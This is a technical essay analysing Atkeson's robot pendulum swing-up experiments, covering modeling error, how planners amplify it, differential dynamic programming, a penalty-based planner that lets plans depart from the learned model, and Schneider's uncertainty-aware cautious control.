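These figures indicate only the size of the effect, because in the real plans the hand could keep moving during the climb. They are consistent with what the robot did. A pendulum that passes the upright position at 4 radians per second has about 14% more energy than the climb requires. Raising the drag constant from 0.0125 to 0.015 adds about 7% on a single climb, and compensating for drag on the earlier backswing would add more.

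Refitting did not find the drag value that worked, probably because the fit compares predictions with observations one frame at a time. In the same equation, at a turning speed of 5 radians per second, changing the drag constant from 0.010 to 0.0125 changes the predicted speed in the next frame by 0.0125 radians per second, or a quarter of 1%. The predicted position changes by only about a hundredth of a degree, which is hard to detect with cameras. Over 60 frames, though, the difference in speed compounds to 14%. A model can therefore fit the data well frame by frame and still be wrong about whether the pendulum will reach the top.

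Atkeson and Schaal tuned the constant to 0.0125 for the result, so it should not be read as a better measurement of the friction in the hinge. It could have compensated for any loss of energy in the movement. A plan with more energy would help if the hinge was stickier than the equation allowed, or if the arm delivered too little acceleration. Success with the adjusted constant does not distinguish between these explanations.

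For the same reason, the constant might not work for a different movement. Suppose the arm delivers only 90% of the planned acceleration. The energy lost this way depends on how hard the hand accelerates, whereas the energy lost to drag depends on how fast the pendulum turns. An increase in drag that makes up for the weak arm in one swing-up could therefore be too large or too small for another. A correct model of the arm would apply to both, but the robot would have needed far more data to learn it.

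### Correction without a model

In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal concluded more generally that it was useful to add a "task level direct learning component" to the planner, to compensate for structural modeling errors and slow model learning. In the 1990s, "direct" meant that the component learned without a model. It used only the outcome of the attempt, as the ball-throwing robot had done when it aimed short because its throws were landing long.

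The drag adjustment fits this description, even though the drag constant is part of a model. Ordinary model learning would have chosen the constant that best predicts the pendulum's movement, whereas this adjustment depended only on whether the pendulum had gone too high or not high enough. The planner then used the new constant to plan a complete hand movement, so the search covered one number instead of the acceleration at each of 120 frames.

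Atkeson and Schaal named two problems, slow model learning and structural modeling error. A model that learns slowly will improve with more data, and the correction saves the robot from having to wait. With a structural error, the robot may need the correction permanently. The robot cannot easily tell which problem it has when a plan first falls short, but an adjustment based on the outcome can help with either.

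As in ball throwing, this correction works only if the model is roughly right, because planning with a higher drag constant has to make the real pendulum go higher, as it does in the equation. The task also has a simple measure of failure, which is too little energy or too much. If the robot had to get several things right at once, it would need more adjustable numbers and more trials to set them.

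### Three causes of the shortfall

Three things could have kept the pendulum from reaching the top, and they call for different remedies.

The arm may not have carried out the planned movement accurately. In that case, the plan could fail even if the pendulum equation were exact, and the remedy would be better control of the arm. Comparing the planned hand movement with the one the cameras recorded could test this explanation. If the hand followed the plan and the pendulum still fell short, the cause was something else. The comparison would have to cover accelerations as well as positions, but accelerations are hard to estimate from images because small errors in position become large errors in acceleration.

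The robot's task also differed from the human's. This mattered most in the imitation trial, which relied on the assumption that what had worked for the person would work for the arm. It mattered less once the robot planned with a model fitted to its own attempts, because those data came from its own hand and pendulum. However, the cost function still penalized departures from the demonstration, even if the arm could not reproduce that part of the human movement.

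Finally, the pendulum equation may have had the wrong form. The best evidence is that refitting changed little while the plans still failed. Together with the high value of b in large data sets, this suggests that adjusting the constants further could not make the equation much more accurate. But if the robot treated the planned acceleration as the hand's actual acceleration, errors in the arm's movements would also distort the fit. In that case, imperfect execution and structural modeling error are hard to separate, because the equation is wrong partly because it leaves out the arm.

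### Was the planner exploiting the errors?

The planned trials show that the model's errors mattered, but not that the planner favored plans that relied on those errors, a stronger claim that Atkeson made about planners in general in 1997. To see the difference, suppose a swing-up needs 75 units of energy, the robot can choose among three swings, and the planner picks the weakest one that the model predicts will be enough.

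| Swing | Energy delivered | Prediction of model A | Prediction of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Medium | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Strong | 80 | 90 | 80 |

Model A overestimates every swing by 10 units. The planner picks the medium swing, which falls 5 units short. The planner has not exploited the model's error, because that error is the same for all three swings and would have been present however the swing was chosen.

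Model B is correct about two swings and overestimates the weak one by 20 units. Its average error is smaller than model A's, but the planner picks the one swing it gets wrong, because the error makes that swing look better than it is. The chosen swing falls 15 units short.

The pendulum equation probably behaved more like model A. An equation with two constants makes smooth predictions, and if its drag is too low, it is too low for every movement. It has no gaps between data points where a planner could find an action that looks unusually good. The error would still vary somewhat between movements, so a planner could favour movements that the equation made look better than they were. With a penalty on acceleration, the planner would also tend to choose plans with no energy to spare, which are the first to fail when the model is optimistic.

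Both plans based on fitted constants fell short. A planner that exploited the model's errors would produce this result, but so would a drag constant that was too low. Telling these causes apart would require comparing the model's errors on planned movements with its errors on similar movements chosen without the planner, such as random variations of the demonstration. If the errors on the planned movements were larger and more often optimistic, the planner's search would be part of the cause. Five trials, only two of them planned with fitted constants, are too few for that comparison.

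## Why did planning fail with a nonparametric model?

The pendulum equation had not been accurate enough with any choice of its two constants. Atkeson then tried locally weighted regression, which has no fixed equation, on the same swing-up task. He wanted to avoid the equation's structural modeling errors and to find out whether the robot needed to know the form of the physics in advance. Differential dynamic programming, a planning method that worked well with learned parametric models, "did not work at all" with the nonparametric ones. The failure occurred while computing the plan, before the arm had one to carry out.

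The new model assumed only that the pendulum's next turning speed depended in some way on its current angle and turning speed and on the movement of the hand. Atkeson tuned it by cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fit, and quickly found that the hand's position and speed hardly mattered. This agreed with the pendulum equation from physics, which also leaves them out.

### Planning along a single path

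Dynamic programming finds the lowest achievable future cost from every state, which takes a lot of computation on a grid. The swing-up state consists of four numbers, so a grid with 100 values for each has 100 million cells.

Differential dynamic programming, a method from the 1960s, avoids the grid by working close to one path at a time. Jacobson, in *Differential Dynamic Programming Method for Bang-Bang Control Problems*, described it as applying the principle of dynamic programming near a nominal path that need not be a good one. It repeats four steps:

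1. Take a path and a policy for staying near it.
2. Run the policy on the model, one time step after another, to see where the simulated path goes.
3. Work backward from the end of that path, calculating how the future cost would change if the state at each step were slightly different.
4. Use these values to improve the policy, and start again.

To illustrate both passes, let the model be x′ = x + u and the movement last two steps. Each step has a cost of x² + u², and the final state has a cost of x². Starting from x = 4, a policy that always sets u = 0 gives the path 4, 4, 4, with a total cost of 48.

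The backward pass starts from the final cost, x². One step earlier, the best action minimizes u² + (x + u)², which gives u = −0.5x and a future cost of 1.5x². At the first step, the best action is u = −0.6x and the future cost is 1.6x². Running this new policy forward gives the path 4, 1.6, 0.8 at a cost of 25.6.

One round is enough here because the model is linear. For a pendulum, the method replaces the model at each step with a linear approximation and the future cost with a quadratic one. Both are accurate only near the current path, so the method needs many rounds.

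The result is a planned path x\* with planned actions u\*, together with a rule for small departures from it:

u = u\* + K(x − x\*)

The gain K sets how strongly the robot corrects a deviation at each moment. Atkeson valued this because the robot could respond to disturbances and modeling errors during the movement instead of following a fixed sequence of commands.

The method had already done well on pendulums in simulation. In *Using Local Trajectory Optimizers To Speed Up Global Optimization In Dynamic Programming*, Atkeson (1994) applied it to a pendulum with a motor at its hinge. He showed three locally optimal movements: one went straight up, one first moved away from the goal, and one swung back and forth to build up energy. Each was better than similar movements but not necessarily the best overall, so he compared paths from many starting points to find the best one.

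Atkeson and Liu (2013), in *Trajectory-Based Dynamic Programming*, later solved a two-link swing-up with about 12,000 stored states, where a grid would have needed 100 million. They assumed the dynamics were known and left planning with an erroneous, partly learned model to future work.

### Where the computation broke down

Atkeson reported three difficulties in using differential dynamic programming with learned nonparametric models. One was finding a starting path that obeys the model, meaning that each state is the one the model predicts from the previous state and action. The human demonstration, an obvious candidate, did not meet this requirement for a good model of the robot's task. The robot had already copied the demonstrated hand movement, and the pendulum had risen less than halfway. A good model would predict that same poor swing from the hand movement, not the swing in the demonstration.

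The robot's first trial also provided no data from the upper half of the circle, so a locally weighted model had to extrapolate there. Any starting path that reached the top had to pass through this region.

The forward simulation also often "blows up". Each prediction becomes the input to the next one, so an error can carry the simulation into regions far from the data, where predictions are worse. Suppose a real system follows x′ = 0.9x and therefore settles towards zero. The robot has two records, at x = 1 and x = 1.1, and the measured next states are 0.89 instead of 0.90 and 1.00 instead of 0.99. With two records, the fitted line passes through both, whatever their weights, so the model is x′ = 1.1x − 0.21.

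| Step | Real state | Simulated state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −0.75 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −5.3 |
| 50 | 0.005 | −127 |

The first prediction is almost right, but the fitted slope is 1.1 instead of 0.9, so the model describes an unstable system. The planner therefore has to improve a path that ends at −127. The swing-up plan covered 120 frames, more than twice as many steps as this table.

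A simulation can also diverge when the model is accurate, if the real system is unstable and the current policy does not stabilize it. For example, if the robot's pendulum started at rest a tenth of a degree from upright, with the hand still, it would be about 10 degrees away after one second. Good gains would prevent this, but the planner needs a usable simulated path to compute them.

Finally, the backward pass depends on the slopes of the model, which were often quite inaccurate early in learning. In a system with one state and one action, the size of the gain is

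V″AB / (R + V″B²)

where A and B are the slopes of the predicted next state with respect to the state and the action, R is the curvature of the charge for the action, and V″ is the curvature of the future cost. The method computes V″ from the slopes at all the later steps, so errors build up backward as well as forward. In the example above, an uncontrolled start at x = 1 leads to a sum of squared states of 5.3 over 50 steps if the slope is 0.9. If the slope is 1.1 and the path grows in proportion, the sum is about 66,000.

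The billiards robot could correct an over-optimistic prediction by taking the shot and recording the miss. If a planner cannot finish its computation, the robot has no movement to try, so it collects no new data where the model was wrong.

### Plans that look cheap because the model is wrong

Atkeson's general explanation for these problems was that "planners amplify modeling error". One way they do this is by searching for plans with low predicted cost. The prediction can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. In his words, "the planning process seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost".

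The effect occurs even if the model is right on average. Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions of these costs have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

| Plans compared | Average predicted cost of the chosen plan | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
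| 2 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 10 |

The figures for 2 and 10 plans come from *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), which reproduces an analysis of the effect by James Smith and Robert Winkler. For 100 plans, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an average gap of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest errors. Because the errors are distributed symmetrically around zero, the lowest is on average half that distance below zero. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) uses this symmetry in the same calculation.

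Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that does not assume normal errors. Stated in terms of costs, it compares the chosen plan with the truly best plan. The chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's, and its real cost is no lower. The difference between real and predicted cost, real minus predicted, is therefore at least as large for the chosen plan as for the best plan. If the predictions are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best plan and so averages zero or more for the chosen plan.

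So far every plan has cost 10, so the planner's optimism hasn't led the robot to a worse choice. It can do so when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a familiar plan costs 10, but there are also 100 untried plans that really cost 15, with independent prediction errors of standard deviation 3. The lowest predicted cost among the untried plans averages about 7.5. In 99% of cases, at least one of them has a predicted cost below 10, and the robot incurs a cost of 15 instead of 10. With a single untried plan, this would happen only 5% of the time.

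A trajectory planner usually adjusts the actions of a single plan in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost, rather than comparing finished plans. In a movement of 120 frames, it can adjust 120 accelerations. Suppose the best plan has a cost of 10, and changing any one of its actions by u really adds u². Suppose also that the model includes a false term of 0.2u or −0.2u for each action. The planner changes every action by 0.1 in the direction that makes the false term negative. Each change lowers the predicted cost by 0.01 but raises the real cost by 0.01. Because the planner chooses every direction this way, the small errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Over 120 actions, the predicted cost falls to 8.8 while the real cost rises to 11.2.

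Both illustrations assume that the errors are independent, which makes the effect large. Ben-Haim reproduces a case with two equally good options in which the effect disappears when the errors are perfectly correlated. If the errors of any two of the 100 plans in the table have a correlation of 0.9, the predicted cost of the chosen plan is about 9.2 instead of 7.5. Real differences between the options also reduce the effect. With three equally good options, the chosen one is on average 0.85 standard deviations worse than predicted, but this falls to 0.22 if the true values are one standard deviation apart.

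The flexibility that lets a nonparametric model follow the real dynamics also gives the planner more independent errors to choose from, which may partly explain why planning worked differently with parametric and nonparametric models. Errors in the pendulum equation tend to affect all similar swings alike, so the planner gains little by choosing one swing over another. In a locally weighted model, nearby predictions share data and therefore errors, but predictions in distant regions depend on different records and can be wrong in different directions.

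Planning failed because the planner computed costs from inaccurate predictions, not because the cost function was badly written. Atkeson used the same kind of cost as with the pendulum equation. If the robot carried out a bad plan with a low predicted cost, this function would give the recorded movement a high cost, whereas a badly written one could give a low cost to a movement that failed the task.

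### Small errors and steep slopes

Planners that use the model's derivatives amplify error in a second way. A slope is the difference between two predictions divided by the distance between their inputs, so when that distance is small, the division magnifies any error in the difference.

If predictions at two points 0.1 apart can each be wrong by 0.01 in either direction, their difference can be wrong by 0.02 and the slope by 0.02/0.1, or 0.2. This is how the slope in the simulation example changed from 0.9 to 1.1. The same error can reverse the apparent effect of an action. If the real slope with respect to the action is 0.1, the model's slope can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. At −0.1, the gain has the wrong sign, and the policy pushes the system further from the planned path.

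Prediction errors affect estimates of curvature more than estimates of slope. Estimating curvature from three predictions 0.1 apart means dividing by 0.1 twice, so errors of 0.01 in the predictions can change the estimate by up to 4. The equations in Atkeson and Liu include this curvature as second derivatives of the dynamics. In 1994, Atkeson had used only linear models of the dynamics, which require slopes but not curvature.

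Taking the predictions further apart reduces the effect of noise, but a straight line over a longer distance follows a curve less closely. For the function y = x², the true slope at x = 1 is 2. If the robot estimates it from records at 1 and a little to the right, with errors of up to 0.01 in each y, the largest errors in the slope are:

| Distance between records | Error from the curve | Largest error from noise | Largest total |
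|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

Even at the best distance, about 0.14, the slope can be wrong by 0.28. Locally weighted regression normally fits its line to more than two records, so some of the noise cancels out. But after only one or two trials, there may be few records near a given query.

Atkeson considered oversmoothing the data, which corresponds to choosing a larger distance in this table. This would give the planner steadier slopes, but he objected that it takes away some of the benefit of a nonparametric model, its ability to follow the shape of the data. The planner would also not be using the model that fits best.

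### Why more data was not an easy answer

Collecting more data before planning would improve the model and shrink both effects, but Atkeson argued that any model that supports fast learning will have errors and noise. His example was the 21-input model of the arm's response to commands, whose inputs are presumably a position, a speed and a command for each of the arm's seven joints.

Dividing the range of each input in half splits this space into 2²¹ regions, or about 2.1 million. Each swing supplies 120 records, so the robot would need at least 17,000 swings to put one record in each region.

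The robot needs only a small part of this space to perform one swing-up, but data are scarce there too. A local linear model with 21 inputs has 22 constants for each output. The 120 records outnumber these constants, but they come from one continuous movement in which the joints move together, so it is hard to estimate each joint's separate effect. Adding quadratic terms raises the number of constants to 253, which exceeds the number of records from two trials.

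Atkeson made this argument about all modeling techniques, both parametric and nonparametric. A correct equation for this arm would have reduced the need for data, but nobody had one.

This argument has a gap, however, because the nonparametric model in the swing-up experiment did not have 21 inputs. Without the hand's position and speed, it needed only the pendulum's angle and speed and the hand's acceleration. Halving the range of each of these three inputs gives eight regions, and a few dozen swings could have supplied thousands of records. Atkeson did not report collecting that many swings, so differential dynamic programming might have worked with a model built from more of them.

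More records might not have helped if much of the error came from the arm. Two swings could have the same pendulum state and commanded acceleration but different joint positions, and the hand could then accelerate differently. A three-input model cannot represent this difference and would treat it as noise. Averaging over many swings would give steadier predictions of the typical result, but the prediction for a particular swing could still be wrong. Removing that error would require the larger model and far more trials, an approach Atkeson rejected because it would greatly slow learning.

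### How far the evidence supports the explanation

The evidence that inaccurate derivatives harmed planning is fairly direct. The backward pass uses the model's derivatives, and Atkeson reported that inaccurate ones led to inaccurate value estimates and ineffective policies. He gave no figures for the size of these errors or the number of failed planning attempts.

There is less evidence that the planner exploited errors to lower the predicted cost. To do this, a planner must find a plan with a low predicted cost. The reported difficulties with differential dynamic programming arose before that point, because the method had no valid starting path, its simulations diverged or its policies were ineffective. These failures are consistent with the claim that planners exploit errors, but they would also occur if planners never did.

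Atkeson did not measure how much of any plan's low predicted cost came from modeling error, and he did not say that the arm had carried out such a plan and failed. His explanation draws on his experience with these planners. It is statistically plausible, because choosing among uncertain predictions tends to favor optimistic ones, but the size of the effect on this robot is unknown. Arumugam and colleagues later called the same idea "planner overfitting".

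The planning method may also have caused some of the trouble. Differential dynamic programming can take too large a step even with an exact model, because its approximations are accurate only near the current path. A common safeguard is to apply only part of the computed change and check that the simulated cost falls. Atkeson did not say whether his program did this. The safeguard might have kept some simulations from diverging, though it would not have corrected the model's slopes.

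The replacement planner allowed the plan to deviate from the model, but with a penalty. Planning still failed when Atkeson set the penalty too high. Diverging simulations and noisy slopes cannot explain that failure, because the planner did not simulate the model forward and its search method, Powell's method, needs no derivatives. There may have been no good plan that was fully consistent with the learned model. But a very high penalty also makes the objective function hard to minimize, because almost any change to one part of the path increases it, so the search may have stalled for purely numerical reasons.

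## Did it help to let the plan disobey the model?

Atkeson replaced differential dynamic programming with a planner that still used the locally weighted model, but whose plans no longer had to follow the model's predictions exactly. With this planner, the SARCOS arm swung the pendulum up on its third trial, counting the failed imitation. Atkeson concluded that a planner should not be entirely consistent with a learned model. The result is good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for that conclusion, because the new planner differed from the old one in several ways.

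### Turning the model into a penalty

In differential dynamic programming, the planner chooses the actions and the model computes the states that follow from them. Atkeson had the new planner choose the states and the actions separately. A plan could then include a state that the model did not predict from the step before, but each mismatch added to the cost. The planner minimized

total cost = sum over k of [C(x_k, u_k) + λ|x_{k+1} − f(x_k, u_k)|²]

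where

- k is the number of the time step;
- x_k is the whole planned state at that step, which for the swing-up means the angle and turning speed of the pendulum and the position and speed of the hand;
- u_k is the planned action, the hand's acceleration;
- C(x_k, u_k) is the cost of one step, which penalizes departures from the demonstration and large accelerations, as before;
- f is the learned model, so f(x_k, u_k) is the next state it predicts;
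- |x_{k+1} − f(x_k, u_k)|² is the squared size of the mismatch between the planned next state and the predicted one;
- λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty on a mismatch.

A plan with a single step shows what λ does. Suppose the target is x = 1, an action u costs u², and the model predicts that the action leads to x = 2u. The planner minimizes

(x − 1)² + u² + λ(x − 2u)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and u to zero gives u = 2λ/(1 + 5λ) and x = (1 + 4λ)/(1 + 5λ).

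| λ | Planned action u | Planned state x | State the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Very large | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At λ = 0, the model has no influence, and the planned state reaches the target without any action by the robot. At λ = 1, the robot makes most of the effort, but the planned final state is still 0.17 closer to the target than the model predicts. As λ grows, the plan approaches the one that follows the model exactly.

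### A path without a policy

Atkeson represented the planned states and actions as B-splines, smooth curves built from short polynomial pieces. A few adjustable numbers, which he called knot points, control the shape of each curve. A movement of 120 frames with four state variables and one action has 600 values to choose, but five curves with 12 knot points each would have only 60. (He did not report how many knot points he used.) Curves with so few knot points can rarely match the model's predictions exactly at every frame, so this representation was practical only when the plan was allowed to deviate from them.

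The search started from the human demonstration, which differential dynamic programming could not use. This search could, because it treated the demonstration as a plan with some mismatches to reduce. Atkeson adjusted the knot points with Powell's method, which minimizes a function along one direction at a time and gradually replaces the directions with more useful ones. He found Powell's method convenient but not particularly efficient.

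In exchange, he gave up the policy and the value function, which estimates future cost from each state. The new planner produced only a path, with no gains for correcting deviations from it. This probably mattered little during the swing-up, because the vision delay left the robot little chance to correct a fast swing, and a separately learned controller took over at the top.

Losing the value function matters more for finding the best movement overall. Atkeson had used value functions to compare plans from neighbouring starting points, because the value function along one path predicts the cost of starting slightly to one side of it. If every plan's cost matches its neighbours' predictions, the plans together give the best policy. Without value functions, the planner could not make this check, so it could return a movement that was better than similar ones but not the best overall.

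### The three trials

| Trial | How the hand movement was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy of the human hand path | Less than halfway up |
| 2 | Plan from a model fitted to trial 1 | A little higher |
| 3 | Plan from a model fitted to trials 1 and 2 | Success |

The second plan had to cover the upper half of the circle, where the robot had no data. It fell short, but unlike the attempts with differential dynamic programming, it gave the arm a movement to carry out, which produced new data. Two trials supplied about 240 records, and the model built from them was good enough for the third plan. The robot added the new data and planned again, and Atkeson reported no hand-adjusted constant like the drag in the parametric experiment.

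He tried values of λ from 100 to 100,000 and found that the exact value made little difference. An experimenter could therefore choose λ without knowing much about the pendulum, whereas the drag constant had needed careful tuning.

Learning failed when λ was zero. The optimal plan is then the demonstrated states with no acceleration, and new data can't change it. If the arm followed the planned hand positions, it would repeat the imitation that had already failed, and if it followed the planned accelerations, it would not move. Planning also failed when λ was too high, perhaps only because the search stalled. In the one-step example with λ = 100,000, changing x by 0.01 while keeping u fixed adds about 10 to a total cost of 0.2, so the search has to change x and u together, along a very narrow valley, to make progress.

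λ mattered surprisingly little within the working range. The change in drag that separated failure from success in the parametric experiment altered the predicted speed by only 0.0125 radians per second in each frame of a fast swing. With angles in radians and distances in metres, a mismatch of that size over 60 frames would add about 0.9 to the cost at λ = 100 and about 940 at λ = 100,000, whereas accelerating the hand at 5 m/s² for a single frame adds 25. At the low end of the range, the planner could therefore have ignored an important loss of energy while adding very little to its cost. Atkeson did not explain why this caused no trouble. The search may have stopped before it found such plans.

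### Why an inconsistent plan can work

The arm carries out only the planned hand movement, and the pendulum responds according to physics. The planned pendulum path affects the result only by influencing which hand movement the planner chooses. A plan can therefore contradict the model and still work, as long as its hand movement suits the real pendulum.

A mismatch between the plan and the model is equivalent to an imaginary push that moves the state to its planned value. The planning objective penalizes this push with weight λ, but no motor supplies it when the plan is run. In the one-step example, the plan therefore uses a smaller action, which may or may not help, depending on how the model is wrong. The next table compares the real costs of the consistent plan (u = 0.4) and the plan for λ = 1 (u = 0.33).

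| Real effect of the action | Cost of the consistent plan | Cost of the plan for λ = 1 | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = u | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| x = 2u, as the model predicts | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| x = 3u | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The plan that disobeys the model does better when the action is stronger than the model predicts and worse when it is weaker. The pendulum had been falling short, so smaller actions are unlikely to explain the success. Letting the plan disobey the model is also somewhat at odds with Atkeson's diagnosis that planners seek out favourable modeling errors, since the new planner could assume more of them.

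The better explanation is that the new method stops errors from accumulating along the path. The earlier model fitted to two records, x′ = 1.1x − 0.21, reached −127 after 50 simulated steps, while the real state settled close to zero. The penalty compares the plan with the model's one-step predictions, each of which starts from the planned state rather than from the previous prediction. Along the real path, the model's error is 0.01 at the first step and never exceeds 0.21. The squared errors add up to only 1.6 over the 50 steps.

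Suppose the cost of each state is x². The path that obeys the model has a total cost of about 90,000. The real path has a cost of about 5, plus about 1.6 for each unit of λ, so its total at λ = 100 is about 163. The planner doesn't know the real path, but the penalty no longer prevents it from choosing something similar. If λ rises above about 57,000, however, the diverging path that obeys the model has the lower cost. That threshold is specific to this example, but it shows how too high a penalty can bring back the original problem.

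The cost function also helped keep the plan realistic. It penalized departures from the demonstration, which pushed the plan toward a movement that had swung a similar pendulum upright. If the cost had depended on the final position alone, only the penalty for disobeying the model would have kept the intermediate states realistic. Atkeson did not report testing the planner without a demonstration.

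### Letting λ change

Atkeson interpreted λ as a measure of confidence in the model. He suggested that it could increase with time or with the number of trials, so that early plans could depart further from the model and later ones would follow it closely. In the experiments, he kept it constant during each set of trials.

He also suggested a different λ for each prediction, since locally weighted regression can estimate how reliable its predictions are near each query. If λ were proportional to the sum of the regression weights, then in the first worked example of that method, a mismatch at the query 4 would be penalized about a ninetieth as much as an equal one at 1.5. The plan could then depart from the model where the model was extrapolating, while still following it closely where data were plentiful.

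One difficulty is that the planner would be penalized least for departing from the model in places the robot had never visited. It could route a movement through such a region by assuming almost anything would happen there. This might help exploration, like the grid learner's assumption that unvisited states had no future cost, but it is risky when every failure takes a whole swing.

The confidence estimate can also be misleading, because it leaves out bias. A local line fitted to many precise records of a sharply curved function can have a narrow prediction interval and still be wrong. λ would then be high just where the planner needed some freedom to depart from the model. A parametric model has a similar problem. Atkeson and colleagues noted that its confidence estimates usually assume that some choice of constants describes the world perfectly, and this was probably not true of the pendulum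 equation.

Later researchers used a changing penalty mainly to help the search. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation* (2021) describes a planner that chooses actions together with latent states, which are compressed descriptions of the situation that a neural network learns. At first, the planner lets these states deviate from the model's predictions, which helps it escape plans that are better than similar ones but poor overall. By the end, it requires the states to match. Atkeson was not the first to plan states and actions together, a general technique called collocation that goes back at least to the 1980s. He differed in deliberately leaving the final plan inconsistent with the learned model, because he did not trust the model.

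It is hard to tell how inconsistent his final plans were with the model, because he didn't report the mismatches in the plans that the robot carried out. In the one-step example, the mismatch is down to 0.002 at λ = 100 and is a thousand times smaller at λ = 100,000. If the robot's plans behaved similarly as λ neared the top of its range, the final plans may have followed the model closely, and the freedom to disobey it would have mattered mostly during the search.

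### Smoothing the model instead

The other remedy Atkeson considered was to oversmooth the data and keep the plan consistent with the resulting model. Locally weighted regression offers several ways to oversmooth. One is to widen the bandwidth, the range over which stored records influence a prediction. Another is ridge regression, which works like adding invented records that pull the local slopes towards a prior guess, often zero.

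There is a good argument for using more smoothing than cross-validation selects. Atkeson and colleagues described cross-validation as an unbiased guide to performance on new data from the same distribution as the old. A planner's queries come from a different distribution, because its search can reach states and actions the robot has never tried. The amount of smoothing that gives the best predictions of the recorded swings may therefore be too little for planning new ones.

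Too much smoothing would cause its own errors in the swing-up. The turning effect of gravity on the pendulum follows a sine curve. A straight line fitted to evenly spread, equally weighted records within half a radian of each query underestimates the curve's height by 4%. Widening the range to one radian cuts the effect of noise on the slope by almost two thirds, but increases the underestimate to 16%. The model would then also underestimate the energy needed to lift the pendulum by 16%, and the plan could fall short even if the arm carried it out perfectly.

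Oversmoothing would flatten the curve wherever the model was used, even where there was enough data to fit it accurately. The penalty leaves the model unchanged, so the robot can change λ later without refitting it. But a smoother model might have allowed Atkeson to keep differential dynamic programming, with its policy and value function. He did not report trying this on the robot.

### How much the penalty contributed

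The B-splines may have helped even without the penalty. In the earlier example with 120 independent actions, small false terms in the model led to a plan with a predicted cost of 8.8 and a real cost of 11.2. Suppose instead that the actions must be equal in groups of ten, as a rough stand-in for a smooth curve, and that the signs of the false terms are random. Most of the false terms within a group then cancel, and the predicted and real costs average 9.88 and 10.12. A smooth path therefore gives the planner much less opportunity to exploit scattered errors, whatever the value of λ.

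Powell's method, which needs no derivatives of the model, may also have helped. The failure at high λ is the best evidence that the penalty mattered, because the splines and the search method presumably stayed the same. A clearer test would have been to enforce the model exactly, using a search method suited to strict constraints and starting from the same demonstration and data.

Atkeson described the behaviour in the three trials as "quite repeatable". He did not say whether he meant the final swing-up or the whole learning sequence, and he gave no success rate over repeated learning runs. The method was also tested on only one task on the real robot.

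The parametric experiment took five trials, two more than the nonparametric one, but this does not show that the nonparametric model learned faster. Each experiment has only one reported sequence, and nobody ran the two under matched conditions with the same planner and starting data. Atkeson and Schaal concluded more modestly that the robot could learn and use both kinds of model.

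## Did it help to tell the controller how uncertain its model was?

Atkeson let his plans depart from the learned model because he did not fully trust it. The planner in Jeff Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) still relied on the model, but included the model's uncertainty in the cost of each action. Schneider tested it on a simulated cart that had to move to a new position while balancing a pole. His planner completed the move, while one that used the same data but treated the model as exact dropped the pole.

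### Caution and probing

Schneider adapted the idea from dual control, a branch of control theory about controlling a system while still learning how it behaves. Each action changes the state, but it also produces data. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, divided the expected cost of an action into three parts:

- The deterministic part is the cost if the model is exactly right.
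- The caution part is the cost of present uncertainty, which the action can make more or less harmful but cannot remove.
- The probing part is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions. An action that produces informative data reduces it.

A controller that considers only the deterministic part follows certainty equivalence.

A one-step problem shows the effect of caution. Suppose an action u changes the error from x to x + bu, and the best estimate of b is 1, with variance s². The expected squared error is then (x + u)² + s²u², which is smallest at u = −x/(1 + s²). On average, this action removes the whole error if s² is zero, 80% of it if s² is 0.25, and half of it if s² is 1.

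Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a two-step problem in which the controller did not know the effect b of its action. The table gives the average costs over 10,000 runs for two initial estimates of b, both with a variance of 0.5.

| Method | First action, b estimated at −0.5 | Average cost | First action, b estimated at 0 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
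| Caution without probing | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Caution and probing | 2.00 | 12.65 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best first action found by simulation | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

Caution alone achieves almost all the possible improvement when the estimate is −0.5, but none when it is 0. With an estimate of 0, an action may well have an effect, but it is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, so on average it is not worth the effort. The controller therefore does not act and learns nothing about b.

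This problem can reinforce itself, because an uncertain controller takes small actions, which produce little data, and if the system is changing, the uncertainty grows. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark, recommends cautious controllers for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, but not for time-varying systems in general. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes one remedy, which is to add a term to the cost function that rewards actions for improving the estimates.

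### Why Schneider left out probing

Schneider kept caution and left out probing because he wanted to prevent disasters during learning, and probing would sometimes mean taking a worse or riskier action to gather data. His typical case was a production line run conservatively. The existing data cover only a small range of conditions, and the managers want the line to respond faster but cannot risk losing much production during learning.

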